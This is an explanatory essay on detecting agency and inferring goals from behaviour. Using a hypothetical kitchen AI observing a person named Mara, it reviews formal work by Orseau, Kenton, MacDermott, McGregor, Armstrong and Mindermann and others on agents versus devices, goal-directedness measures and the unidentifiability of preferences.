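Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle moving through a small maze with four coloured balloons. Described as a device, the triangle reacts to the square in front of it and to its own last move, which gives 24 possible situations and about 280 trillion possible rules. Described as an agent, its goal is to reach one of the four balloons. The table gives the negative log likelihood of each path, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that a mixture assigned to it. Lower numbers mean a better fit.

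| What the triangle did | Device | Agent | Odds, from equal priors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | 290 million to 1 for device |
| Went straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | 940 to 1 for agent |
| Took 66 steps to a balloon that was 36 away | 83.53 | 72.04 | 98,000 to 1 for agent |
| Turned whenever it met a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 | 110 billion to 1 for device |
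| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | 12 to 1 for device |

The odds for each row are e raised to the difference between its two numbers. For the direct path, the difference is 18.16 − 11.31 = 6.85, and e^6.85 is about 940. The roundabout path is even stronger evidence of a goal. Orseau and colleagues explain that the balloon was hard to reach, which makes up for the wasted steps.

The test has no option for things that neither description suits, such as the random path. Guessing each of the path's 100 moves by rolling a fair four-sided die would score 100 × ln 4, or 138.6, which is better than both mixtures. "Device" wins only because it fits slightly less badly than the other description.

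Another path headed for one balloon, then turned around and went to a different one. The device mixture scored 64.49 and an agent with a single fixed goal scored 92.14, where lower is better, so the odds favored a device by about a trillion to one. When Orseau and colleagues allowed the agent to switch goals, its score fell to 30.30, and the odds favored an agent by 700 trillion to one. People often change their minds, so an observer whose hypotheses leave that out could watch Mara start toward the glass, turn back to answer the door, and conclude with great confidence that she is a device.

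Like an assistance game, the test requires labels to be supplied in advance. Orseau and colleagues assume "a clearly identified system" with known inputs and outputs. The kitchen AI would have to identify the system, its inputs and its outputs itself, and it would need to consider many more possible goals than the four balloons.

For the general case, Orseau and colleagues consider a simplicity prior over all computable devices and goals. But a device can be a program that contains a planner and a goal, so any agent can be rewritten as a device with a description longer by at most the length of the planner. If the planner takes 1,000 bits, the evidence can favour "agent" by at most a factor of 2^1000, which is too large a limit to matter in practice. In a programming language that has planning built in as a three-bit command, the limit is 8 to 1, however long the observation lasts. Orseau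 and colleagues also consider a prior that penalises computing time. This has the opposite problem, because it penalises devices for time spent planning but not agents, and everything may start to look like an agent. They suggest compensating by doubling the length penalty on goals.

### Changing what an action leads to

A rock that happens to fit a pipe exactly is ideal for stopping the water. "It wants to stop the water" describes its behaviour well, but if someone widened the pipe, the rock would not respond. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) use this example in *Discovering Agents* to criticise the test of Orseau and colleagues, which considers only what a system actually did. They add that a single yes-or-no choice gives the test little evidence, because the choice already has a very short description.

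"Discovering Agents" defines agents as systems that would change their policy, the rule by which they choose actions, if their actions affected the world differently.

Suppose a mouse stands on the middle of three squares. Cheese is on the right nine times in ten and on the left otherwise. The floor is icy, so the mouse moves the way it chose with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. Going right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. The experimenter then changes the ice so that the mouse slips the other way with probability 0.75. Once the mouse has learned this, it should head left, which again gets the cheese with probability 0.7. A mouse that switches is responding to the consequences of its choice.

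The mouse has to be able to find out about the change. Kenton and colleagues imagine putting it on the same ice many times and recording its choices after it has settled into a habit. Changing one outcome without its knowledge after the habit has formed would not be a fair test.

A further experiment separates what the mouse wants from how it gets it. The experimenter makes the mouse equally likely to get cheese wherever it ends up. If the mouse then stops responding to changes in the ice, its position mattered only as a means to the cheese. Kenton and colleagues prove that a procedure built from such experiments correctly identifies decisions and goals under certain assumptions. One is that agents always respond optimally to the changes, which is a strong assumption for a mouse or for Mara.

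The obvious experiment in the kitchen is to move the glass. If someone slides it from the left side of the table to the right, Mara reaches right. That is some evidence that she has a goal, but a robot arm with a fixed rule for grabbing the nearest glass would do the same, because the glass's position is an input to its rule.

Leaving the glass alone and changing what reaching for it achieves is more informative. If Mara is told that the glass contains vinegar, she will probably go to the tap, and if she is told that the tap is off as well, she might look in the fridge. Once she knows about the vinegar, moving the glass makes no difference to her, so she must have wanted it for the water. By contrast, if a plumber moves the drain halfway up the side of the sink, the tap water still runs to the lowest point and collects there.

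An AI with a good enough model could run these experiments in simulation, but it would have to simulate Mara learning about the vinegar. Kenton and colleagues say their method reliably classifies humans as agents because humans adapt when suitably informed, and language makes it easy to inform them. In a model that describes only atoms, no variable records what Mara knows. If the AI just swaps the water molecules for vinegar, she will reach for the glass exactly as before, and the experiment will classify her as a mechanism, like the rock in the pipe.

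Whether a thermostat counts as an agent depends on whether the observer includes the process that created it. If someone replaces the heater with a cooler, an installed thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold, so the thermostat alone isn't an agent. Its designers would have wired it differently had they known about the cooler, so the thermostat together with the process that created it does count as one. Kenton and colleagues reach the same conclusion about most systems trained by reinforcement learning, because the training process adapts but the finished policy is frozen. A current language-model agent is harder to classify, since it can read that one of its tools has changed and revise its plan without any change to its weights.

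Kagan et al. (2026), in *A quantifiable information-processing hierarchy provides a necessary condition for detecting agency*, also make adaptation essential. They distinguish systems that only react, systems that have memory but follow fixed rules, and systems whose rules change with their own past activity. They consider such change necessary for agency, but not sufficient. By that standard, AlphaGo's policy network alone can't be an agent, though Orseau and colleagues use it to show how strongly a purely reactive system can invite the intentional stance. The disagreement matters little for locating Mara, because she both pursues goals and learns.

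A more serious difficulty is that someone has to choose the variables before any experiment begins. If the model contains "hand on glass" but nothing about drinking, Kenton and colleagues' procedure will label "hand on glass" as the goal. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge this dependence and add that the coarseness of the variables can affect whether the procedure finds an agent.

They also report that the procedure failed on an assistance game, in which a person and a robot share one goal. It assigned both players' decisions to a single agent. An AI assistant that used the procedure to find Mara, after helping her for a while, might count itself as part of her.

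### How much goal-directedness?

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) replaced the yes-or-no verdict with a score. It criticises *Discovering Agents*, which MacDermott also worked on, for needing a modeller to mark some variables, such as the slipperiness of the ice, as "mechanisms". The same causal model can give different answers with and without these marks.

The score measures how much better an observer can predict a system by assuming that it is pursuing a particular goal than by guessing at random. For a single choice, the predictions come from the exp(βQ) rule used in inverse reinforcement learning. The observer tries every β and keeps the one that predicts best:

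$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_\beta \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\log \pi_\beta(D) - \log \frac{1}{n}\right].$$

D is the system's choice, n is the number of options, π is how the system actually behaves, and π_β is how it would behave if it pursued the goal U with reliability β. MEG stands for maximum entropy goal-directedness, because π_β is as random as it can be while achieving a given level of success.

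If a mouse goes toward the cheese 80% of the time, predictions made with the best β match that rate exactly, and their average log probability is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50. Random guessing gives ln ½ = −0.69, and the mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes toward the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because β can be negative, and reliable avoidance is no more likely to be an accident than reliable pursuit. A system always scores zero with respect to something it can't affect.

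Scores are higher for more demanding goals and in larger problems, where a system has more chances to show that its success isn't luck. MacDermott and colleagues trained policies to cross a windy grid beside a cliff. When they enlarged the target area from one square to four, the score for the official goal fell from 37.8 to 18.9, because more policies would succeed by luck. When they let a neural network search for the goal that fitted best, the score stayed between 32 and 36, because the policy always went to the nearest target squares and so appeared to want only those. A learner using this method might conclude that Mara, who would be happy with any drink, wants this particular glass.

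A theorem by MacDermott and colleagues also shows why this kind of mistake is hard to avoid. Suppose that once you know where the glass ends up, knowing how Mara reached doesn't help you predict whether she gets a drink. Her score for the glass's position is then at least as high as her score for the drink. The measure therefore can't single out the drink as what she wants, but it might be possible to do so by breaking the link between the two, as Kenton and colleagues do.

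Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, but some of their examples support this less than they seem to. In one, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes. Rajcic and Søgaard point out that random behaviour is then as good as optimal behaviour, and doubt that the measure can handle this. But if every choice leads to the same payoff, the measure gives zero for any behaviour, which seems right. Their stronger point is that a score of zero doesn't mean the mouse lacks the goal. MacDermott and colleagues agree that a lack of evidence for a goal doesn't prove its absence.

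Their other objections are harder to answer. The mouse may want this cheese, any cheese, or relief from hunger, and observers have no general way to decide how finely to describe its goal. Causal models also become much harder to solve when they include two mice that react to each other instead of a single agent, and the same problem arises for Mara because she shares a kitchen. Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that looking inside a system will help. They trained up to 1,000 small networks on one of two tasks, but a classifier trained to identify the task from a network's weights did no better than chance. This is evidence against reading goals from raw weights, but weaker evidence against methods that examine a model's internal activity while it works.

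Researchers have since refined the measurements for language models. A system may fail to reach a goal because it isn't trying or because it lacks the ability. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) separates these cases by measuring the abilities a task requires and then checking whether the model uses them. Most of the models tested did not fully use their abilities. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tests an agent in altered environments and on tasks with several goals, and also probes its internal representations. An AI looking for Mara would not know which system to study or what goal it had, as the researchers did in both studies.

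### Is an atom an agent?

Physicists can write the laws of motion as if particles were trying to minimise something. For a particle of mass m and speed v in a potential V, the action of a path is

$$S = \int \left(\tfrac{1}{2} m v^2 - V(x)\right) dt,$$

the kinetic energy minus the potential energy, added up over time. Consider all the paths that lead from one given place to another in a given time. The particle takes a path on which tiny detours leave S unchanged to first order, and over short enough times this is the path with the smallest S. A helium atom drifting through the kitchen therefore seems to have a goal and to pursue it without ever making a mistake. If that is enough for agency, the kitchen contains about 10^28 agents, and every one of them is more rational than Mara.

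But the supposed goal is only the law in a different notation. Requiring that tiny detours leave S unchanged gives

$$m\,\frac{d^2x}{dt^2} = -\frac{dV}{dx},$$

which is Newton's second law. The two descriptions agree about every possible path, so no observation could favour one over the other. In quantum mechanics an atom has no single path, and the action determines how the possible paths combine, but that is also a way of writing the law.

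A thrown stone shows what the goal description leaves out. Suppose a one-kilogram stone is thrown straight up at 10 metres per second and returns to the hand after two seconds, taking gravity as 10 metres per second squared. The action of its path is about −33 joule-seconds. The action would be −25 for a path of the same shape but half as high, and 0 for one twice as high, so the real path has the lowest action of the three.

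That comparison includes only paths that end back in the hand. If the stone could end up anywhere, its action would be much lower, about −133, if it left at 20 metres per second and finished 20 metres up. The real stone doesn't do this. Predicting its flight from the "goal" of low action requires already knowing where it will be in two seconds, whereas Newton's law requires only its current position and speed.

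Someone who knows that Mara is thirsty and wants to drink can predict that her hand will end up at the glass without knowing what route she will take. She may start from the sink or the sofa, and she may have to step around a chair.

In the test of Orseau and colleagues, the goal "keep the action low between these two points" assigns the same probability to a path as Newton's law does. Even after a billion steps, the odds therefore depend only on the lengths of the two descriptions. If stating the end point takes 20 extra bits, the odds are about a million to one in favor of a device. Someone could state a goal that takes no more bits than the law, such as "move as Newton's equation requires". The odds would then stay even however long one watched, much like those for the thermostat. By contrast, a single walk to a balloon raised the odds for the triangle to 940 to 1.

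Changing the potential changes the atom's path, so the atom might seem to pass the test of Kenton and colleagues, but the force that bends its path acts on the atom where it is now. If an experimenter puts a trap further along and leaves the present force alone, the atom moves exactly as before until it reaches the trap. Mara, by contrast, changes her route before she reaches a hole in the floor, even if she has only heard about it.

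Kenton and colleagues advise against models whose variables are not logically independent, meaning that a value of one rules out a value of another. Their advice counts against treating an atom's whole path as its decision and the action as its payoff, which someone might do to argue that a new potential leads to a new decision. The action is calculated from the path, so once the potential is fixed, the path determines it completely. No experimenter can break that link, as they could the link between a mouse's position and its cheese.

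The atom's score on MacDermott and colleagues' measure depends on the target. They warn that any system with a fixed response to each situation gets the maximum score toward its own actions if the observer allows complicated enough goals, so they see little point in scoring a language model toward the text it produces. A high score for the atom toward its own movements would mean just as little. A more useful target would be something else the atom can affect, such as whether the glass leaves the table. One helium atom has so little influence on the glass that its score toward that target should be close to zero.

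### An observer that already has the atoms

The same reasoning creates a difficulty for Mara. Lancaster University's *The intentional stance* quotes Dennett's version of an objection by the philosopher Robert Nozick. In it, Martians far more intelligent than humans arrive on Earth and can predict everything on Wall Street from its subatomic particles. They see moving particles where people see brokers and bids, and they don't need the intentional stance.

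The kitchen AI is in the same position as the Martians. If its model already gives Mara's next movement a probability close to 1, adding a description of her goals can't noticeably improve the prediction. Predictive accuracy alone therefore gives the AI no more reason to say that Mara is thirsty than to say that the atom wants low action.

But the two descriptions also differ in how much computing they need. Following a person's 10^28 atoms for a minute takes an enormous amount, while predicting what she will do from "she's thirsty" takes almost none. A prior that penalises computing time would heavily favour the goal description, so a machine with limited resources has a practical reason to use it. The same prior wouldn't favour describing an atom as having a goal, since comparing the atom's possible paths takes at least as much work as applying the physical law.

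The philosopher Jonathan Bennett gives a reply that doesn't depend on how much computation prediction takes. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, he considers an animal that looks for food in many different ways in response to different sights and smells. He doubts that these movements share any mechanistic feature that movements unrelated to food lack. They belong together because they are all attempts to get food. Similarly, Mara might pick up the glass, turn on the tap, open the fridge or ask her partner to pass her something. These actions involve different muscles and atoms, and a perfect physical model can predict each of them without grouping them together.

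The AI could discover the grouping by running its model many times with the glass moved, the tap off or the fridge empty, and noticing that different movements keep ending with Mara having a drink. Ordinary prediction wouldn't require those runs, so the designers would have to give the AI a reason to do them and some idea of which changes to try and which outcomes to compare.

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues that choices like these are unavoidable. Anyone who calls a system an agent must first decide where its boundary lies, which variables could cause its actions, which goals are meaningful and which changes in behaviour count as adapting. Without such decisions, a thermostat stuck at 20 degrees has the goal of setting the room to 20 degrees, and a rock has the goal of convincing everyone that it's a rock. The argument is philosophical, and the paper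 leaves a formal definition and proof to later work.

They call these choices arbitrary, which seems too strong when the task is to tell Mara from an atom. Mara counts as having goals under many choices that someone might make for other reasons, while the atom counts only if someone writes a goal specially for it. But there is no agreed rule for which choices are allowed. *Math for AI safety* (September 2026), an invitation to mathematicians, still lists precise and measurable definitions of "goal" and "belief" among the field's needs.

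## Can behaviour alone settle who has goals, and which?

"These are atoms" and "this is Mara" are both true of the same part of the kitchen. Bayes' rule moves odds between hypotheses that exclude each other, such as "the glass holds water" and "the glass holds vinegar", and one sip is enough to shift the odds between those two. No observation can shift the odds between the atoms and Mara, because whatever happens fits both descriptions. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) make this point about mechanisms and goals in general in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, where they treat the two as different kinds of explanation for the same behaviour rather than as competing hypotheses.

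The odds from the agents-and-devices test therefore compare two ways of predicting a system's moves. They don't show that an agent has no mechanism. An observer can use data to learn which description predicts those moves with fewer resources or, if the data are about the designers, which description the designers had in mind when they wrote "the human".

Behaviour might therefore leave two things open: whether anything in the kitchen has goals, and which goals it has.

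### A goal for every system

McGregor and colleagues imagine a theorist who knows how a system would respond to any sequence of inputs. To attribute a goal to the system, the theorist invents a "teleo-environment", which receives the system's actions and returns sensor readings. At each step it also outputs either success or no success, which the system can't see. If the system's behaviour gives it the best possible chance of at least one success, the theorist may say that it acts as if it believed it was in that environment and wanted to succeed there.

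For Mara, the actions might be movements of her arm, and the readings might be what she sees and feels. One teleo-environment that suits her is a kitchen where clear liquid in a glass is nearly always water, and where success means swallowing some. The real glass could hold vinegar, because the framework describes only the world she acts as if she is in. It specifies her beliefs and her goal together, so the theorist can't vary the goal while holding the environment fixed.

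The first result is that every system has at least one teleo-environment. One is an environment where success is impossible. All behaviour is equally good there, so a stone and Mara are both optimal.

A trivial description of this kind fits everything, so McGregor and colleagues also ask when a system's behaviour is the only optimal one in a teleo-environment. They prove that this is possible for deterministic systems and no others. Suppose Mara tosses a coin to choose between water and juice, and this is optimal for some goal. Always choosing water must then be just as good, because if it were worse, always choosing juice would be better than tossing the coin. Tossing the coin is therefore not the only optimal behaviour.

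For any deterministic system, a theorist can construct an environment in which success is certain only if the system behaves exactly as it does. For example, each step that matches its actual behaviour could bring a one-in-two chance of success, while a single departure ends all further chances. In this sense, a kitchen tap that runs whenever someone opens it has the goal of doing exactly what it does.

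So no behaviour is unique to agents, which McGregor and colleagues see as a challenge for any test that identifies agents by their behaviour. The agents-and-devices test can partly meet this challenge because it gives different goals different weights, and a goal that specifies every movement of a tap would get very little weight. The teleo-environment framework has no such weights, and McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that it can't yet rank attributions by how natural or useful they are. They suspect that studying agents with limited abilities might provide an answer.

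Limits on memory change one of the results, because a random policy can be the only optimal one for someone who forgets. For example, a driver may need to take the second of two identical exits but be unable to remember whether she has passed the first. If she always turns, she takes the wrong exit, and if she never turns, she misses both. Tossing a coin at each exit gets her onto the right road a quarter of the time, which is the best she can do.

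The framework also shows how a goal can distort the beliefs an observer infers from behaviour. Suppose Mara wants a glass of water by her bed tonight. She has asked her partner to bring one, which he does nine times in ten, and she can't check whether he has. Her actions affect this goal only if he has forgotten, so she fetches a glass herself, just as she would if she were sure he had forgotten. McGregor and colleagues prove that an observer can always consistently update the beliefs attributed to an optimal agent as if the goal had not yet been achieved. But those beliefs may differ from the ones the agent's evidence supports.

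### Checking a description against inner states

Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, use more than a physical system's behaviour to determine whether an observer can consistently describe it as solving a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). In a POMDP, an agent can't see the state of the world directly, but receives clues about it, chooses actions and collects rewards.

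The system has an inner state m, which each input i changes and which determines the output ω(m). The observer proposes a decision problem and a map ψ that translates every inner state into a belief, meaning a probability for each hidden state of the world. Two conditions must hold:

$$\psi(m') = f(\psi(m), \omega(m), i) \quad \text{and} \quad \omega(m) = \pi^*(\psi(m)).$$

The first requires that, when an input moves the system from m to m′, the new belief is the one Bayes' rule (written f) gives from the old belief, the action and the input. The second requires the output to be the best action for the current belief.

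Biehl and Virgo base an example on a decision problem with a known solution. The machine's inner state is a number from 0 to 1, which the observer reads as the probability that the world is in state 1 rather than state 2. If the number is 0 and input 1 arrives, the machine's rule changes the number to 0.25.

The observer checks this against the decision problem. An agent that is certain of state 2 takes action 1, after which the two states are equally likely. Input 1 has probability 1/5 in state 1 and 3/5 in state 2. After input 1, the belief in state 1 should therefore be 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.3), which is also 0.25. The description is consistent only if every possible step passes this check.

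This test allows Mara's beliefs to be wrong, as long as they are consistent with one another. It also allows many physical states to share one belief, so a molecule that moves in her liver needn't change what the observer says she thinks. But it requires perfect Bayesian updating and perfect choices, so a person who forgets or miscalculates would fail it. Biehl and Virgo say they made these assumptions for precision, not realism.

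An empty description can also pass the test. For any deterministic machine, the observer can suppose that the hidden state is a copy of the machine's own inner state, and that the reward is for whatever output the machine gives in that state. Both conditions then hold. The test can refute a particular account of what a machine believes and wants, but it can't show that a deterministic machine has no goals.

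### What the observer has to choose first

Both approaches start with a system that someone has already separated from its surroundings. McGregor and colleagues assume a fixed set of inputs and outputs and complete knowledge of how the system would behave. Biehl and Virgo also assume that the observer knows its inner states and how they change. The kitchen AI would have to find these variables itself, as with the agents-and-devices test.

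Abel and colleagues hold that no method can avoid such choices, and they call the full set a reference frame. One of their examples comes from the physicist Niels Bohr. When a person uses a stick to feel her way, it seems to be part of her, but she might instead examine it as an object. In a learning program, the boundary could include the whole neural network and its random-number generator, or only the last few layers. The program's optimal policy can depend on where the boundary is drawn.

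The source of an action also depends on a frame. When a wrecking ball knocks down a wall, an observer could say that the wall acted by falling over. It seems better to trace the action to the ball and its operator, but an observer can do that only with a causal model that includes them. On adaptation, Abel and colleagues quote Lotfi Zadeh's 1963 remark that every system is adaptive with respect to something.

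According to this argument, whether there is an agent at all depends on a reference frame, but that doesn't make the answer a matter of taste. A car's speed also depends on a reference frame, and everyone on the road uses the same one. People who watch Mara in the kitchen share most of a frame too, and the designers would have to give it to the AI or give the AI a way to find it. Abel and colleagues suggest that Dennett's idea of usefulness could become a principle for choosing frames, but they leave comparing it with other principles to later research.

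### Ambiguities that more observation can remove

Suppose the AI has somehow established that Mara is an agent. It may still be unable to tell what she wants, even if she follows the exp(βQ) rule exactly. Take any reward function r and add a bonus that depends on where she is:

$$r'(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\Phi(s')] - \Phi(s).$$

Here s is the current state, s′ is the next one, γ discounts later rewards, and Φ can assign any number to each state. If Φ is 5 in the kitchen and 0 elsewhere, Mara gains almost 5 points for walking in and loses 5 for walking out. Over time the extra terms cancel, leaving only a constant that depends on where she started, so they never affect her choices. An AI might conclude that she loves entering the kitchen and hates leaving it, and nothing she did there would contradict this.

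*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) shows that no amount of data from one environment can remove this ambiguity. Adding data from a second environment can remove it because the bonus depends on where each action leads, so a bonus that cancels in this kitchen generally won't cancel in an environment where the same actions lead to different states. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a 2021 proof that data from two sufficiently different environments determines the reward function up to a constant.

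An agent's beliefs can be ambiguous even when its goal is known. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) describe a medical AI that chooses between two treatments and knows exactly how well each works for its current patients. Doctors then start giving every patient a second drug that improves blood pressure. The AI's record fits at least two models of the world. In one, the first treatment would now work for 20% of patients and the second for 80%. In the other, the first would work for 80% and the second for 40%. An observer who doesn't know which model the AI has learned can't predict its choice.

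Bellot and colleagues also work out when an observer can rule out some of the AI's possible choices in the new setting, but in this example the observer can't rule out any. Here too, the observer could in principle learn the AI's choice by watching it treat patients who take both drugs.

### Five accounts of one reach

Some ambiguity remains even after an observer has seen everything an agent would ever do. This is the subject of Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They represent a person as a reward function R and a planner p. The planner turns the reward function into a policy π, which gives the person's action in every situation:

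$$p(R) = \pi.$$

The planner p includes all the person's skill, biases and mistakes. A learner sees only the person's policy π and must infer both p and the reward function R from it. Armstrong and Mindermann assume the learner already knows π completely, so further observation can't help it.

For any reward function, some planner produces the observed policy π, such as the planner that ignores its reward function and always outputs π. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any reward function.

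A simplified version of Mara's reach shows what this means. The glass in front of her usually holds water but occasionally holds vinegar, which looks the same. She reaches for it either way. In the table, leaving the glass alone always scores zero. The last column shows what an AI would do if it accepted the account in that row and tried to raise Mara's score.

| Account of Mara | How her planner chooses | Score for reaching: water | Score for reaching: vinegar | What the AI would do |
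|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible | Best option, given what she can see | 1 | −1 | Replace vinegar with water |
| Perfect planner | Best option | 1 | 1 | See no reason to replace the vinegar |
| Planner that ignores reward | Always reaches | 0 | 0 | Have no reason to do anything |
| Perfect planner, reversed | Worst option | −1 | −1 | Keep every glass away from her |
| Sensible, reversed | Worst option, given what she can see | −1 | 1 | Replace water with vinegar |

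All five accounts predict the same reach. In the account with the perfect planner, Mara gets a point for whatever she does, so nothing she does can count as a mistake. In the one whose planner ignores reward, she acts from habit and wants nothing. In the fourth, she hates everything she does and always fails to avoid it. Armstrong and Mindermann call these three degenerate. The last account is the sensible one with a minus sign in front of both the reward function and the planner, and the two signs cancel.

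An AI can't protect itself by hedging, either. Suppose it must give Mara the glass or take it away, and the right choice is worth 1 to her and the wrong one −1. If it tosses a coin, it expects to lose 1 point compared with the right choice, which is half the largest possible loss. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show that, whatever the AI does, some reward function that fits the person's behaviour makes its loss at least half the worst possible.

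### Why a simplicity prior doesn't settle it

Learners usually choose among so many hypotheses by preferring short ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's length by the shortest program that produces it, and argue that this doesn't favour the sensible account.

The argument starts with the shortest pair of planner and reward function that fits Mara's behaviour. Running the planner on the reward function gives her policy, so a program for the policy needs only a few more instructions than the pair. A few further instructions, such as "ignore the reward and do this", turn the policy into any of the three degenerate accounts. If these additions take 20 bits in all, each degenerate account is at most 20 bits longer than the shortest pair.

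That isn't enough to defeat the sensible account. Under a simplicity prior, a 20-bit difference in length favours the shorter pair by about a million to one, so the sensible account would easily beat the degenerate ones if it were the shortest pair. The argument therefore also requires the sensible account to be substantially longer than the shortest pair, which Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture.

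They support it by pointing out how much a sensible account has to specify. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person would have to include the size of each such bias in every situation. People also disagree about which choices are mistakes. In another study, American and Indian participants explained the same behaviour differently. Some people also change their minds about what is rational after hearing an argument.

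This shows that the sensible account is long, but Mara's behaviour is complicated, so any program that reproduces it will also be long. If her brain contains something like goals and a planner, the shortest program for her behaviour may contain them too, and the degenerate accounts would have to include that program and add to it. If her brain isn't organised that way, a sensible account would need extra information to identify which parts of her behaviour are mistakes. The conjecture seems plausible only in the second case, and nobody has shown which case applies to people.

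The reversed account is harder to dismiss because it differs from the sensible one by two minus signs, which take only a few bits. Which of the two is shorter depends on the programming language, and no observation will change the odds between them.

Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. A penalty for computing time doesn't remove the planner that ignores reward, which runs about as fast as the policy itself. Limiting the length of the planner alone, or of the reward function alone, doesn't help because each degenerate account makes one of the two trivial. A learner could require the planner and reward function to be about equally long. That would exclude all three degenerate accounts but allow mixed ones, such as a planner that ignores reward in half of all situations and plans perfectly in the rest.

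### Useful accounts and likely planners

Commenters discussed these results under Armstrong's informal version of them. One argued that no way of dividing an agent into a planner and a reward function is the true one unless someone built the agent that way, though some ways are more useful than others. He had picked up a knife that morning and made a sandwich when he could have stabbed himself, and he thought this one example was enough to rule out most of the degenerate reward functions. Armstrong replied that so many others would remain that ruling them all out would amount to writing the right reward function by hand.

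We can largely settle whether something is an agent by asking whether attributing goals to it helps predict what it does. Saying that a tap wants to do exactly what it does doesn't help anyone predict what it will do next, while saying that Mara is thirsty helps someone who has watched her for a week predict the eighth day. This test also counts against describing her as a perfect planner or as a planner that ignores reward, because an observer who hasn't yet seen all her behaviour can't fill in the details of either description. But the reversed version of the sensible account predicts the eighth day just as well as the sensible one, so predictive usefulness can't settle whether the AI should bring her water or vinegar.

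A prior over planners can. Armstrong and Mindermann note that the probability of a policy given a reward function depends on how likely each planner is:

$$P(\pi \mid R) = \sum_p P(\pi \mid R, p)\, P(p).$$

Suppose the AI starts out 99% sure that Mara's planner picks the better option and gives the remaining 1% to a planner that picks the worse one. It also thinks she is equally likely to like or dislike water. After she reaches for water once, it is 99% sure that she likes it. After a thousand reaches it is still 99% sure. Its confidence comes entirely from the prior, because liking water with the first planner predicts the same reaches as disliking it with the second.

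Requiring β to be positive in the exp(βQ) rule is an assumption of this kind, because it excludes planners that tend to pick the worse option. But the rule treats mistakes as random, and people also make systematic ones. If Mara forgets her umbrella on most wet mornings, an AI that allows only for random slips will eventually conclude that she likes getting wet. Some researchers have modelled particular biases, such as giving too little weight to the future, and inferred them along with the person's preferences. Others have let a learner adjust a flexible planner that starts close to noisy rationality. These methods help a learner work out which goals an agent has, but they assume that there is an agent.

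### Treating regret as evidence of error

A learner needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption, which is an assumption about a person's reward function or planner that observation can't supply. People routinely judge what others want and where they go wrong, and their judgements often agree. Since the impossibility result applies to people too, Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they didn't learn from observation.

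A learner could assume that people's expressions of regret are accurate. If someone regrets an action, it scored lower than the alternative, and if they are glad of it, it scored higher. Suppose Mara sips the vinegar and says, "I wish I hadn't." Reaching for vinegar must then score below zero, which rules out the perfect planner, the planner that ignores reward and the reversed version of the sensible account. On another day she drinks the water and says, "That's better." Reaching for water must then score above zero, which rules out the reversed perfect planner and leaves only the sensible account in the table.

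Her remarks alone couldn't have done this, because speaking is also behaviour. Her complete policy already includes both remarks, and each account can be extended to predict them. The assumption is needed to treat the remarks as information about her reward function.

The assumption sometimes fails. Mara might praise a drink she dislikes because a guest made it, or express regret because someone expects an apology. The designers would then have to list the situations in which regret is sincere, and a long list would bring back much of the original difficulty. The assumption also applies only to something that can express regret, so the AI must already have found Mara and learned to understand her.

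### Other evidence about what someone wants

People sometimes approve of choices they don't make, as when someone endorses saving for later but spends now. A commenter on *Learning human preferences* (Armstrong, 2020) proposed that a learner compare what people approve of with what they do. If preferences affect both, but a bias affects each differently, then the differences between them offer clues about the bias. The commenter expected this to reduce the number of assumptions a learner needs, but not to eliminate them, since someone still has to say that approval is evidence about preferences.

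Armstrong himself hoped that a few labelled examples would let an AI use everything people have written about the mind. Designers might label the effect of the social security numbers as a bias, for example, and add that people are at least weakly rational. If this works, the AI learns roughly what people mean by "preference" and can read psychology papers as information about preferences. It may fail because biases and preferences are too entangled. Armstrong considers the effect of an irrelevant number on someone's choices formally very close to a matter of taste. An AI that hadn't grasped the distinction between biases and preferences could predict every word of a psychology paper without learning anything from it about what people want.

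Language models trained since then can talk about biases and preferences much as people do, which favours the optimistic case for an AI that learns from human writing. The kitchen AI has data only about atoms, so it would need to find the writing among them and work out what the writing means before the examples could help.

But the learner could look inside Mara's head. Armstrong and Mindermann give an example from poker. Alice has a full house, which loses only if Bob holds the two remaining tens. That is unlikely, but he has been betting very confidently. She calls, matching his bet so that they compare cards. She might want the money and have calculated that his cards are probably worse. Or she might want to flatter him by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that he holds the tens. The two reward functions are exact opposites but lead to the same call.

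The program that Alice runs could show which goal she has. One version estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half, while the other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below one half. Inner evidence might also help establish that she is an agent, by showing that she compares options before acting. But neurons have no labels, and an observer can use even a labelled program only if labels such as "cards" and "chance of winning" mean what they seem to mean.

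Even a program with clear labels can fail to settle what a person wants. Armstrong describes an agent that keeps pressing one button until somebody else presses a switch, and then presses a second button instead. The switch might override what the agent wants, as coercive brain surgery would. It might instead free the agent to do what it had wanted all along, or change what it enjoys. All three accounts fit the complete program, and an AI that could alter Mara's brain would need to know which one applied to her.

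## Why the person, and not their cells or their society?

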